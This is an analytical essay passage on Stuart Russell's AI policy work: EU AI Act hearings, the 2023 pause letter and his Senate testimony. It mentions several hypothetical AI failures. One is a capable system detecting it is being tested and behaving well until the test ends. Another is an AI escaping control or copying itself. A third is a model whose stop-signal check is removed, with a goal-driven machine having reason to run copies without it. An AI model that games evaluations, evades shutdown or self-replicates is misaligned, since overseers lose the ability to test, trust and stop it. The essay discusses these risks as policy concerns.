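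Russell's hopes for the profession were much the same as in *Human Compatible*. Fitton (2022), in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as wanting researchers to stop thinking of ethics as something "insufferable ethicists" impose on them. He thought building provably beneficial systems should be part of being a good AI researcher, just as healing people is part of being a good doctor. When an audience member suggested that every AI centre should have a resident philosopher, Russell agreed and said that a real conversation between ethicists and designers is what works.

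He also thought that companies would want to follow his principles, since a disaster would bring them bad publicity and large payouts. But they also want to be first to market, so he called for codes of conduct. This was the weakest of his proposals, because a company can profit by breaking a code. Suppose it would earn 10 if it and its rival both took their time, and 15 if it rushed while the rival waited. It would then follow the code only if the penalty for breaking it were more than 5. A professional body might impose such a penalty by expelling members, as medical councils do, but AI companies belong to no such body. A government would therefore have to set the penalty, which would make the code a regulation.

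### How far the lectures were lobbying

In three of the four lectures, Russell asked for things that only a legislature or government could do, so he was already doing a good deal of policy advocacy in 2021. But he had long supported the weapons treaty, and redistribution addresses a danger other than loss of control. To prevent loss of control, he still relied on researchers to adopt a better design, on companies to see that doing so was in their interest, and on codes of conduct where their interest conflicted with this. He took the same position in *If We Succeed*, published a few months later. The lectures brought his argument to the public, but he still expected mostly other AI researchers to act on it.

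### What he told the European Parliament

On 21 April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first broad law on AI in any major jurisdiction. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and place duties on the makers of systems intended for "high-risk" purposes such as recruitment. Two European Parliament committees held a hearing on 21 March 2022 to help prepare the Parliament's position, and invited Russell, Max Tegmark of FLI and several other experts.

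The main dispute concerned general-purpose systems. In the Act, this term covers models that can do many different tasks, such as GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Russell normally uses it for AGI, which is far more capable. Because the proposal attached duties to a system's intended purpose, it did not cover models with no particular purpose. Amendments circulated in November 2021 confirmed that such models "should not trigger any of the requirements". Russell told the committees that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling", according to Science|Business' *EU artificial intelligence act not ‘futureproof’, experts warn MEPs* (2022).

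His reason was that if a hundred small European companies built products on one American model, the law would make each of them answer for its accuracy and fairness, although only the vendor would have the training data and design information needed to check. Assessing the model once, "at the source", would be cheaper and more reliable, he argued. Tegmark compared those companies to an Airbus that had to fit an engine it was not allowed to look inside and then take all the blame for a crash. He also wanted general-purpose systems to meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the law through the Parliament, said he wanted as few exclusions as possible.

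Some testing can't be done at the source and has to happen where a company puts the model to use. A vendor can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but cannot know whether it will be fair to job applicants in Lisbon until somebody has decided which applicants it will sort and how. Catelijne Muller, whose organisation ALLAI lobbies for responsible AI, offered the committees a compromise. She said that EU law already lets governments consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product, and that they could apply the same test to a general-purpose model.

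Russell's case to the Parliament was also narrower than his case to the public. He told the committees that AI "may determine the course of human civilization", but accuracy and fairness are ordinary product safety issues, and the reasons for checking them don't depend on AGI being possible.

### What the adopted Act contains

The EU adopted the Act on 13 June 2024. Makers of general-purpose models must now keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, which answers much of Tegmark's complaint about the engine. Makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*,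 Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe this as a significant shift from reactive to proactive regulation but question whether authorities can enforce it.

Russell therefore got the inclusion he wanted, but only part of the assessment. The maker of a high-risk product must still show that the finished product is accurate enough, even if it built the product on someone else's model. The Act goes further than his reported remarks at the hearing in one respect, because its preamble lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks of general-purpose models. This is close to the danger he had been describing to researchers since 2013.

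It is hard to say how much Russell contributed to this. Tegmark and Muller argued against the exemption at the same hearing, and the AI Now Institute later published a brief against it from people who mostly stressed present harms, with more than 50 signatories. ChatGPT probably had more influence than any of them. It appeared in November 2022, while the Parliament was still working on its version, and made a law that ignored such systems look out of date.

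Russell did not think anyone could draw a sharp line between what is AI and what isn't. In the interview he described a range of agents from thermostats to human beings, and said it would make no sense to call a program with 17 rules AI but not one with 16. Researchers can work without a sharp line, but a court has to know whether a law applies. The Commission's first draft had tried to define AI with a list of techniques, and the Parliament was still debating the definition on the day of the hearing. The adopted definition follows wording from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers machines that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that affect their surroundings, in pursuit of explicit or implicit objectives.

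This is close to the "agent" in Russell's textbook, which perceives, acts and has an objective. CHAI lists the OECD among the bodies he worked with in 2022 and 2023, though that does not show that he supplied any of the wording. The Act also excludes programs that only follow rules written by people, so an ordinary thermostat does not count, however many rules it has. This test is less arbitrary than counting rules, but companies with borderline products will still argue about what "infer" means.

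Russell's clearest claim to have changed the law concerns recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what social media users see. In *Progress Report*, an account of CHAI's year written with his staff, Russell (2023) reports several calls with members of the Parliament and Commission negotiators, and describes his involvement as "instrumental" in raising recommender systems to the high-risk category. The Parliament included those of the largest social media platforms in the version it approved in June 2023, but negotiators removed them from the list of high-risk uses before the law was adopted.

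The Act does ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but Russell had proposed going further. According to the Hungarian government's *AI where are we now and where can we go from here*, he wanted codes of practice and standards to ensure that a system has no incentive to alter its users' beliefs and preferences. To enforce the ban, a regulator has to show that significant harm occurred or was reasonably likely, whereas a rule about incentives could be applied to a system's objective before anyone is hurt. The Digital Services Act of 2022 came closer to providing the access to data he had asked for, by giving approved researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it did not advance the weapons treaty. In 2026 the EU's institutions were negotiating over whether to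 delay parts of the AI Act.

### October 2022

Russell was by now dividing his time between researchers and politicians. From 7 to 9 October 2022 CHAI held a workshop in Berkeley, funded by the US National Science Foundation, where 51 people from fields including control theory, philosophy and law worked on a research agenda for provably safe AI. On 14 October *The House*, the magazine of the British parliament, published his article "Politicians must prepare for AI or face the consequences". On 18 October he gave a lecture on the promise and peril of AI at the invitation of the Speaker of the House of Lords, and on 20 October he was in Haifa to help launch a community of AI safety researchers in Israel.

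## Spring 2023: the pause letter and the turn to governments

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a more capable model called GPT-4. About a week later, Microsoft researchers who had spent months working with it published a paper claiming that it showed "sparks" of AGI. The Future of Life Institute then released an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell signed it. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profit organisations.

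### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every major developer. If the developers could not arrange this quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Companies could keep selling their existing products, and most AI research would continue. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check that systems built under them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

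The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. A government could do any of this without a pause. FLI's 2015 letter had called on researchers to do more safety work and made almost no requests of governments.

FLI dated the letter 22 March, but it became public on 28 and 29 March, after someone shared it on social media before the planned release. Some people maliciously added false names, so the earliest lists of signatories are unreliable. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. In mid-April, The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight* reported more than 26,000. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September.

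*Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with some of the letter's first signatories, found that almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and that a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Benjamin Rosman, one of those interviewed, said he had weighed up the letter and agreed with it on average. As in 2015, the number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many experts feared losing control of AI. The general public was fairly sympathetic to a pause. In a survey of 2,407 Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, cited in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), 59 per cent supported one.

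### Russell's reasons

Russell explained why he had signed the letter in the *Observer* on 2 April. He hoped it would start a serious conversation about safeguards, though he did not expect the companies simply to obey it. He argued that developers should have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, instead of leaving others to show that it is dangerous. He also reported that a Microsoft researcher had told an audience in Berkeley that the big technology companies would not stop unless governments intervened. Russell concluded that governments had to intervene if the companies refused to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary of his article, *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023).

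He gave his technical reason a few days later in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023). Training a large language model takes something like a billion trillion small adjustments to about a trillion numbers, and nobody understands how the finished network works. To stop a model from giving instructions for chemical weapons, for example, OpenAI relied on people's ratings of its answers, which Russell compared to saying "bad dog" or "good dog". The company announced that GPT-4 misbehaved 29 per cent less often than its predecessor.

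If the older model gave a forbidden answer to one question in 10,000, it would give 10,000 such answers a day when asked 100 million questions. A 29 per cent improvement would reduce that to 7,100. This is useful progress, but it falls far short of the guarantee people expect from an aircraft maker. Russell added that current systems did not threaten to take over the world, as far as anyone knew, because they seemed bad at planning. He was worried about their successors, which he expected sooner than he had a few years earlier.

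This argument puts the burden on companies, but a company accepts it only if somebody can impose it. In his last Reith lecture, in 2021, Russell had expected companies to see that safety was in their own interest, and had called for codes of conduct where it was not. Some weeks after the letter, in a recorded conversation with the World Economic Forum, he was much less hopeful. Asked about voluntary codes, he gave the example of chatbots that offer medical advice to the public, and said a code was no good "because there's money to be made in doing it". He wanted fines like those for speeding, which drivers pay whether or not they have hurt anyone.

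Russell drew a similar lesson from biology. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict their own experiments, which is roughly what he had wanted AI researchers to do. But Paul Berg, one of the organisers, wrote in 2008 that it is too late for such an agreement once commercial interests dominate the discussion. By 2023 they dominated AI. If Berg was right, Russell could have persuaded nearly every researcher and still failed, because researchers no longer decided what the companies built.

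The Microsoft researcher's remark is weak evidence by itself, because one employee cannot speak for an industry. The incentive and the companies' behaviour over the following year support Russell's case more strongly.

He also argued that governments had already accepted the principle. The members of the OECD had agreed in its AI principles that AI systems should work properly and not pose unreasonable safety risks, so "arguably, all the major governments have already supported the petition". This overstated their commitment, because the principles are not binding and a government can endorse them without deciding who judges whether a risk is unreasonable. But they did let Russell present his request as a promise to be kept, which is easier to persuade a minister to accept than a radical new idea.

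For enforcement, he suggested working with the few companies that make advanced chips, which might build hardware that would not run uncertified programs. He still regarded the technical work as essential. He told Science Friday that there was a feasible path to solving the control problem, and that "we had better hurry up" in finding solutions and "getting them into the policy process".

### Present harms

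Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited. The letter's first reference is to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that warned about the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts people from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. They also thought it exaggerates what the machines can do and shifts responsibility away from the people who build them.

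The letter's critics overstated their case in writing that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms". The signatories had asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and automate people's jobs, and had called for watermarks and legal liability. Russell himself often began with present harms. On the radio he spoke of a Belgian man reported to have killed himself after a relationship with a chatbot, and he told the World Economic Forum about an academic whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing invented newspaper articles as evidence. Both sides wanted people to know when they were dealing with a machine and wanted its makers to be held responsible for what it produced.

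But Gebru and colleagues also wanted companies to disclose their training data, and gig workers, artists and migrants to have a say in the decisions. FLI's proposals gave most of the work to laboratories, auditors and regulators. FLI replied that concern about present and future harms is "not mutually exclusive". That is correct in principle, but politicians have limited time, so attention to one could still reduce attention to the other. There is little sign that this happened among researchers. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers in 2024 what worried them most about AI, far more named misuse, misinformation or jobs than existential risk.

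### Research and products

LeCun and Ng, who had both dismissed Russell's worries in the previous decade, discussed the letter online on 7 April. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6 month pause*, LeCun called the proposal "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on the printing press, which he blamed for centuries of intellectual decline. He thought governments should regulate products but not research, because engineers learn to make products safer through research. Ng added that better models would help people in education and health care, so delaying them would also do harm.

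Ng was right that any pause would mean losing some benefits, although a six-month delay to the next model would not have taken GPT-4 away from anyone. LeCun's distinction helps his case less than he supposed, because later in the same conversation he said that OpenAI's work was "product development" and no longer research, and that governments should step in where products endanger the public. By his own rule, a government could regulate the company that the letter mainly concerned.

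LeCun and Russell still disagreed about timing. LeCun wanted companies to release a product on a small scale, stop if it did real harm, and correct the fault, as car makers did when they added better brakes and seat belts. He asked how anyone could design a seat belt before the car existed. Russell preferred to compare AI with nuclear power, where nobody would accept a company that built the reactor first and worked out how to contain it afterwards. LeCun's method is safe only if the system stays within the small trial and people can still withdraw it, which brought the two back to the disagreement from their Facebook debate.

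Ng accepted that precautions are sometimes justified before any harm occurs. He thought the biologists at Asilomar had been right to take them, because a modified virus could plausibly escape from a laboratory. But he saw no realistic way for an AI to escape, since it would have to outwit billions of people, which he considered implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". The disagreement was therefore about forecasts. He spoke of AGI as perhaps 30 to 50 years away, a guess that looks much less safe after three more years of rapid progress.

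### Too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent AI for some two decades, did not sign the letter because he thought it was "asking for too little" (Yudkowsky, 2023). In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he thought making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long as the more than 60 years AI had taken to reach its current level.

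Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide moratorium with no end date. In excerpts from *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called on governments to shut down the large computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the limit over the years as algorithms became more efficient. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of war.

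FLI wanted the six-month pause to get companies to stop racing and agree on rules. It did not expect to solve alignment in that time, and it conceded that even the governance measures would take longer. Russell likewise described the pause as time for regulation to catch up. But Yudkowsky had found a weakness in the letter. If developers must show that a system is safe, it doesn't matter whether six months have passed. A company that could not show this in March and still could not in September would have to keep waiting, perhaps for decades. This requirement is Russell's own principle, and it is closer to Yudkowsky's open-ended moratorium than to a pause of fixed length.

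The two men differed more about how hard the problem was and what a state should risk to enforce the rule. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country makes sense only to someone nearly certain that the alternative is extinction, and Russell was not. He said at the time that he was "not too concerned" about GPT-4 going rogue, and worried more about people misusing it, for instance to write a million personalised pieces of propaganda in a morning.

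### Could anyone enforce it?

Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". They were right about the wording. FLI later suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which most researchers considered a good proxy for a model's power.

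An inspector could estimate that amount without knowing what the model can do. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. That many chips are also hard to hide, because they need a large building and a lot of electricity. But the proxy gets worse over time, because better algorithms allow a smaller run to produce an equally capable model. Yudkowsky's falling limit was meant to deal with this.

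FLI believed that the companies wanted to slow down and kept going only because of their competitors, so a joint public promise to pause would relieve the pressure. But such a promise has the same weakness as a code of conduct, because a company may do better by carrying on while its rivals wait. Ng made a similar point in a Twitter post reported by Fortune, writing that there was no realistic way to implement a pause without government enforcement. Russell agreed, but the two drew opposite conclusions. Ng thought that having governments pause technology they did not understand would be "awful innovation policy".

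Other critics said that China would carry on. FLI answered that six months was too short for another country to catch up. This is a reasonable defence of the letter, but a pause lasting until developers can show their systems are safe would need an international agreement. Russell told the World Economic Forum that people said "but China" as if it won every argument, and that China had just proposed stricter rules than the United States was likely to adopt. Some people read those rules as a ban on language models, because the rules required truthful output, which the models could not reliably produce, but Chinese companies went on releasing them.

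### Who stood to gain

*Measuring the Machine* also records the suspicion that some signatories wanted to hold back their competitors. The obvious target was Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to FLI, as Reuters noted. Within weeks of the letter, the press reported that he was starting an AI company. The suspicion is fair in his case, but Russell had no rival model, and a signatory's motives do not determine whether the argument is right. Critics also pointed out that some of the people calling for restraint ran AI companies and could have paused by themselves. This was true of Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, who signed in March. But a company that stops alone falls behind while the others continue, so the objection mainly shows why the pause had to be joint.

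### What the companies did

There was no general pause. Asked about the letter at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April, Altman said that an earlier draft had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). "We are not and won't for some time," he said. He also thought that the era of ever-larger models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023).

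When the World Economic Forum's interviewer suggested that nobody had paused, Russell replied that this was "up for debate", and mentioned Altman's remark and the Chinese rules. This was generous, since OpenAI had described its own plans without promising anything, and no outsider could check. OpenAI was also still extending GPT-4. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports Altman saying that this work raised safety issues which the letter had "totally left out". A year later, FLI's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote more bluntly in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and that "if anything they have sped up".

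### The Statement on AI Risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and his co-author Norvig signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but leaders of Meta, where LeCun worked, did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names.

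The statement won over people who had stayed away from the pause letter because it did not commit them to any particular action. Altman could sign it and continue building larger models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later explained that the aim had been to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas FLI demanded action, both in the pause letter and in its 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The consensus was still useful to Russell. In the 2010s, opponents had told him that serious people in the industry did not believe in such dangers, and now the heads of three leading laboratories had signed a warning about the most extreme of them. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, was among the critics who saw a different purpose. She called the statement "openly regulatory interference", meaning that the companies were trying to shape the rules they would have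 to follow.

### The letter's effect and ChatGPT's

Russell has said that the pause letter helped get governments to pay attention to AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (September 2023), he returned to his story of the aliens who email humanity and receive an out-of-office reply. After the letter, he wrote, "humanity and its governments returned to the office" and finally read the email. When he spoke to Henshall, he also credited recent advances in AI, saying that these, together with warnings such as the letter, had "made governments receptive". When the World Economic Forum asked why the world was suddenly paying attention, he named ChatGPT, which had given hundreds of millions of people a taste of what real AI would be like.

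The best direct evidence is an April letter from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act, among them Dragoș Tudorache. They wrote that powerful AI and "widespread public access" to it had made them reconsider their work. They cited the pause letter, rejecting its "more alarmist statements" but agreeing with its "core message" that AI needed much more political attention. They promised rules designed for the large models that other companies build products on, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a global summit.

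The lawmakers said that public access to AI had prompted their rethink and that the letter had reinforced it. They might well have written the rules without the letter. When Russell addressed the Parliament's committees in 2022, Tudorache had already said he wanted as few exclusions from the law as possible. The letter's influence is easier to see in what the lawmakers chose to discuss. They asked companies to "maintain control over the evolution" of their systems, which is much closer to Russell's concern than the accuracy and fairness that the 2022 hearing had focused on.

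FLI's 2015 letter also had thousands of signatures, but no group of legislators responded by promising new rules. The comparison is imperfect because the 2015 letter asked less of governments, but the large difference in the response suggests that the public's experience of ChatGPT mattered more than the number or fame of the signatories. ChatGPT could explain why politicians wanted to talk about AI in the spring of 2023, but it explains less well why many of them talked about halting the most powerful systems, an idea that the pause letter had put on front pages.

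The case that the letter influenced later events is weaker. Aguirre lists President Biden's executive order on AI, the AI Act and the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration. All three came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT and the statement that the laboratories' own leaders had signed. Russell said he did not know whether there was "a causal connection" between the letter and the Chinese rules.

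Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was unimpressed by governments' new interest. Six months after the letter, he told the Future of Life Institute that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities, but "No new laws have passed." Russell had already testified before the US Senate in July.

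## July to December 2023: what he asked the US Senate to do

Russell testified on 25 July 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

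The senators needed little persuading. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal opened the hearing by saying he had concluded that the country needed some kind of AI regulator. Hawley complained that Congress talked about the big technology companies and never acted. Neither expected a pause in AI development to solve the problem. Blumenthal said he didn't think one would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush. Russell had signed the pause letter in March, but he did not ask the senators for a pause. He endorsed the ideas they had discussed, including outside testing, licensing, a national agency and an international body, and added some of his own.

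### How the witnesses differed

Amodei wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, with outside and government experts running some of the tests. He also wanted Congress to fund research on testing itself, which he said was in its infancy. His most urgent worry was biological weapons. Anthropic had studied the danger with specialists for six months, and he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI systems could supply all the knowledge an attacker lacked.

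Bengio wanted licences, and research on countermeasures against AI systems that escape control. He proposed secure laboratories in several allied countries, so that the others could respond if one country's government stopped being democratic. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, but said it could not eliminate the risk.

Russell agreed with most of this but wanted stronger evidence than tests can give. In his written testimony, published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described his group's work on Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. On the usual rating scale, a player that far behind should win about one game in 300. But an average player could beat the programs with an unusual, legal style of play. Tests against only normal opponents would have made the programs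 seem unbeatable.

He therefore told the senators that he preferred "mathematical guarantees rather than just best-effort guarantees", and used nuclear power as his model. As he recalled it, regulators first accepted reactor designs expected to have one major core accident in 10,000 years, then demanded a million years, and now demand ten million. With 400 reactors running, the first standard would mean an accident every 25 years and the current one an accident every 25,000. Engineers achieved the improvement by understanding their materials and designs, which nobody could yet do for a large neural network. But the nuclear figure is a calculated probability, not a proof, so the example supports his demand for understanding better than his demand for mathematical certainty.

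| | Russell | Bengio | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for Congress | An agency, and removal of systems that misbehave in specified ways | The same, plus as much spending on safety as on capability | Compulsory testing and auditing |
| A new agency | Necessary | Necessary, partly to speak for the US abroad | Open to a new agency or existing ones, if they act fast |
| People who ignore the rules | Computers that run only software shown to be safe | Countermeasures from secure laboratories | Tighter control of chips and better protection of models against theft |

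### Aircraft, medicines and sandwiches

Russell had argued in April that developers should bear the burden of proof. In his testimony, he wrote that governments apply this principle to nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches. Food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations cover sandwiches than AI systems. He said "so be it" if a developer could not meet the safety criteria.

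The sandwich was a good joke about how little AI law existed in 2023, but it doesn't fit the principle very well. A café follows rules on ingredients and hygiene, and an inspector visits now and then, but the café doesn't have to prove to an official that each new sandwich is safe. Such rules and inspections work because people already know what makes food dangerous.

Medicines are a closer match, although regulators can approve a drug that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they helped far more patients than they harmed. A trial of an AI system is harder to trust because a capable machine, unlike a drug, might detect that it is in a trial, and it would then have a reason to behave well until the trial was over.

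Amodei also compared AI to aircraft, but he asked the senators to imagine the first few years of flight, when people could not yet tell which machines would crash. Russell similarly conceded in writing that nobody knew how to define a criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence, and that nobody had a safe design for governments to require. He therefore proposed narrower requirements, which he described as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

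### Licences and labels

Licensing would give the government a list of who was building what. Companies would need a licence to provide AI systems, and they would register their software, their computing hardware and possibly their large training runs. If a system did harm, the regulator could trace the system to its provider and take away the provider's licence. Russell thought this need not be a heavy burden. He wrote that an American restaurant needs about ten permits, and that about 50,000 new restaurants still open every year.

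Restaurant inspectors know what to look for, though. Large companies can also afford compliance departments that small ones cannot. Axios' *Senate AI forums wrap for 2023 this week* (2023) reported a common suspicion that talk of doomsday was meant to "entrench bigger players". The suspicion persisted in November 2026, when Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that big American laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were reducing their commercial advantage. This is a good reason to distrust rules that the laboratories write for themselves, but a weaker objection to Russell's programme, parts of which would have hurt the large companies first because they had the most products to lose.

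He also asked for an "absolute right to know" whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. A chatbot's provider only has to tell users that it is a machine, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Pictures and videos are harder to label because people share them away from where they were made. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was working on rules for election advertising, objected that a small mark at the end of a fake video comes too late. Russell suggested a big red frame around every machine-generated image.

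Short pieces of text carry no reliable trace of their origin, so Russell described an idea from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. Each provider would keep an encrypted store of everything its models wrote. A social media platform could check an uploaded text against the store without seeing anyone's private conversations. The check would catch text copied directly from a cooperating company's chatbot, but it would probably miss text the user had rewritten and would certainly miss the output of a model running on the user's own computer. Bengio raised this last problem at the hearing and said he did not know how to fix it, beyond persuading companies to stop releasing such large models.

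Russell also asked for a law requiring social media platforms to provide access to data. His group had spent three years negotiating a joint study with one of the large platforms, but the company withdrew at the end. When he mentioned this to an OECD official, the official said Russell was about the tenth person to tell him the same story. Russell wanted the law to cover chatbots too, because a system that talks to hundreds of millions of people could shift public opinion without anyone intending it.

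He also continued his older campaign against autonomous weapons, asking for a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He gave the civilian example of a door camera with a gun. He wrote that the simplest rule would forbid computers to control any device designed to cause physical harm. He had been optimistic about a weapons treaty in the 2021 Reith Lectures, but now called a general ban "politically difficult". He saw a better opportunity in keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because the United States and China had both said they wanted this.

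### Taking systems off the market

When Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, Russell proposed creating an agency and requiring the removal of systems that behave unacceptably. Providers would have to take a system off the market if it copied itself, broke into other computers, helped terrorists build biological weapons or defamed a real person. They could return it to the market only after showing that it would never do so again.

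He expected this rule to make companies fund safety research. By his estimate, investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into companies trying to build AGI, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, and no government agency could match that. But a company that might lose its main product would have a strong reason to find out how the product worked, or to redesign it. The government would only have to recognise certain failures and make them very expensive, without needing to know how to make AI safe.

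The rule is weak because it covers such different failures. A chatbot that falsely accused a real person only once in ten million answers would still defame ten people a day if it gave 100 million answers a day. A strict regulator would probably have had to remove every major chatbot in 2023. Russell knew that developers would call his standard too hard to meet, and told the senators that this was "no excuse". But a newspaper that defames someone pays damages and goes on publishing, and he did not explain why a chatbot company should lose its product for the same offence. The case for removal is much stronger when a system copies itself or helps someone make a virus, because even one such failure might be impossible to undo and damages would come too late.

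A recall also depends on someone finding out about the failure. Blumenthal pointed out that, unlike the aviation industry, AI companies had no duty to report accidents. All three witnesses favoured such a duty, and Amodei said he did not think it would hold back innovation.

Russell also worried about enforcement. He said that companies break federal law every time they make an automated call to someone on the national Do Not Call list, and guessed that they did this hundreds of billions of times a year, or possibly a trillion. A trillion would be about eight illegal calls a day for every American, so he was surely too high. But the calls were a good example of how little a rule does if nobody enforces it, because anyone with a telephone was familiar with them.

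### An agency, a world body and money for research

Russell argued that a new agency would bring expertise into the government and could write rules faster than Congress can pass laws. He cited the EU, which had to add a whole section on large language models to its draft AI Act. He also thought the United States would struggle to negotiate abroad if a dozen offices shared responsibility at home. Blumenthal worried that industries tend to capture their regulators, so he and Hawley wanted people to be able to sue AI companies directly. The witnesses nodded when Blumenthal asked whether they agreed.

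Russell left open whether the international body should copy the agencies that oversee nuclear energy, civil aviation or shipping. He argued that agreement should be possible because every state has an interest in keeping AI under human control, and mentioned the agreement on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The comparison is optimistic, because manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and stay in business, while a country that gives up a lead in AI has nothing comparable to replace it with. He also wanted governments to settle the outlines of an agreement before the summit Britain was planning, which was only a few months away.

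To show that governments were already at work, Russell listed five international processes in which he was taking part:

- At the OECD, he co-chaired an expert group on the future of AI, and he worked with officials on the definition of AI.
- At the World Economic Forum, he co-chaired a council on the future of AI that was studying how to regulate generative AI.
- At UNESCO, he belonged to a group helping member states to turn its recommendation on AI ethics into law.
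- At the Global Partnership on AI, he represented the United States in a working group on responsible AI.
- In the EU, he had given the first drafters of the AI Act extensive analysis, and had since advised members of the European Parliament and spoken to its committees.

He still introduced himself to the senators as "primarily an AI researcher", but he was doing a great deal of government work for a professor who also ran a research centre. Only the EU process could produce binding law by itself. He also complained in his testimony that the many international efforts had little coordination and no clear mandate to reach a global agreement, and he named three of the organisations he was advising.

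Foundations and private donors were paying for most AI safety research at the time. Russell asked for much more public money and suggested an international organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, though not necessarily at a single site. He wanted it to support work on machines that learn human preferences, as in his assistance game, and on systems whose behaviour engineers can prove in advance. Researchers later disputed whether anyone can prove useful things about such complicated systems.

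### Switching off every copy

Russell also wanted providers to have a reliable way to terminate a system, all its copies and any programs derived from it. They would have to do so if they detected certain danger signs, such as self-replication. He took the idea from guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. Microsoft had proposed something similar under the name "safety brakes", and Amodei said it made a lot of sense.

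A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers. Amodei told the senators that such a company can also monitor how people use the model, change it or cut off a user. Once the company has released the model for anyone to download, it can do none of this. A model is a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can delete the part of the software that checks for a stop signal. A machine that works like Russell's coffee robot would also have its own reason to run a copy without that part.

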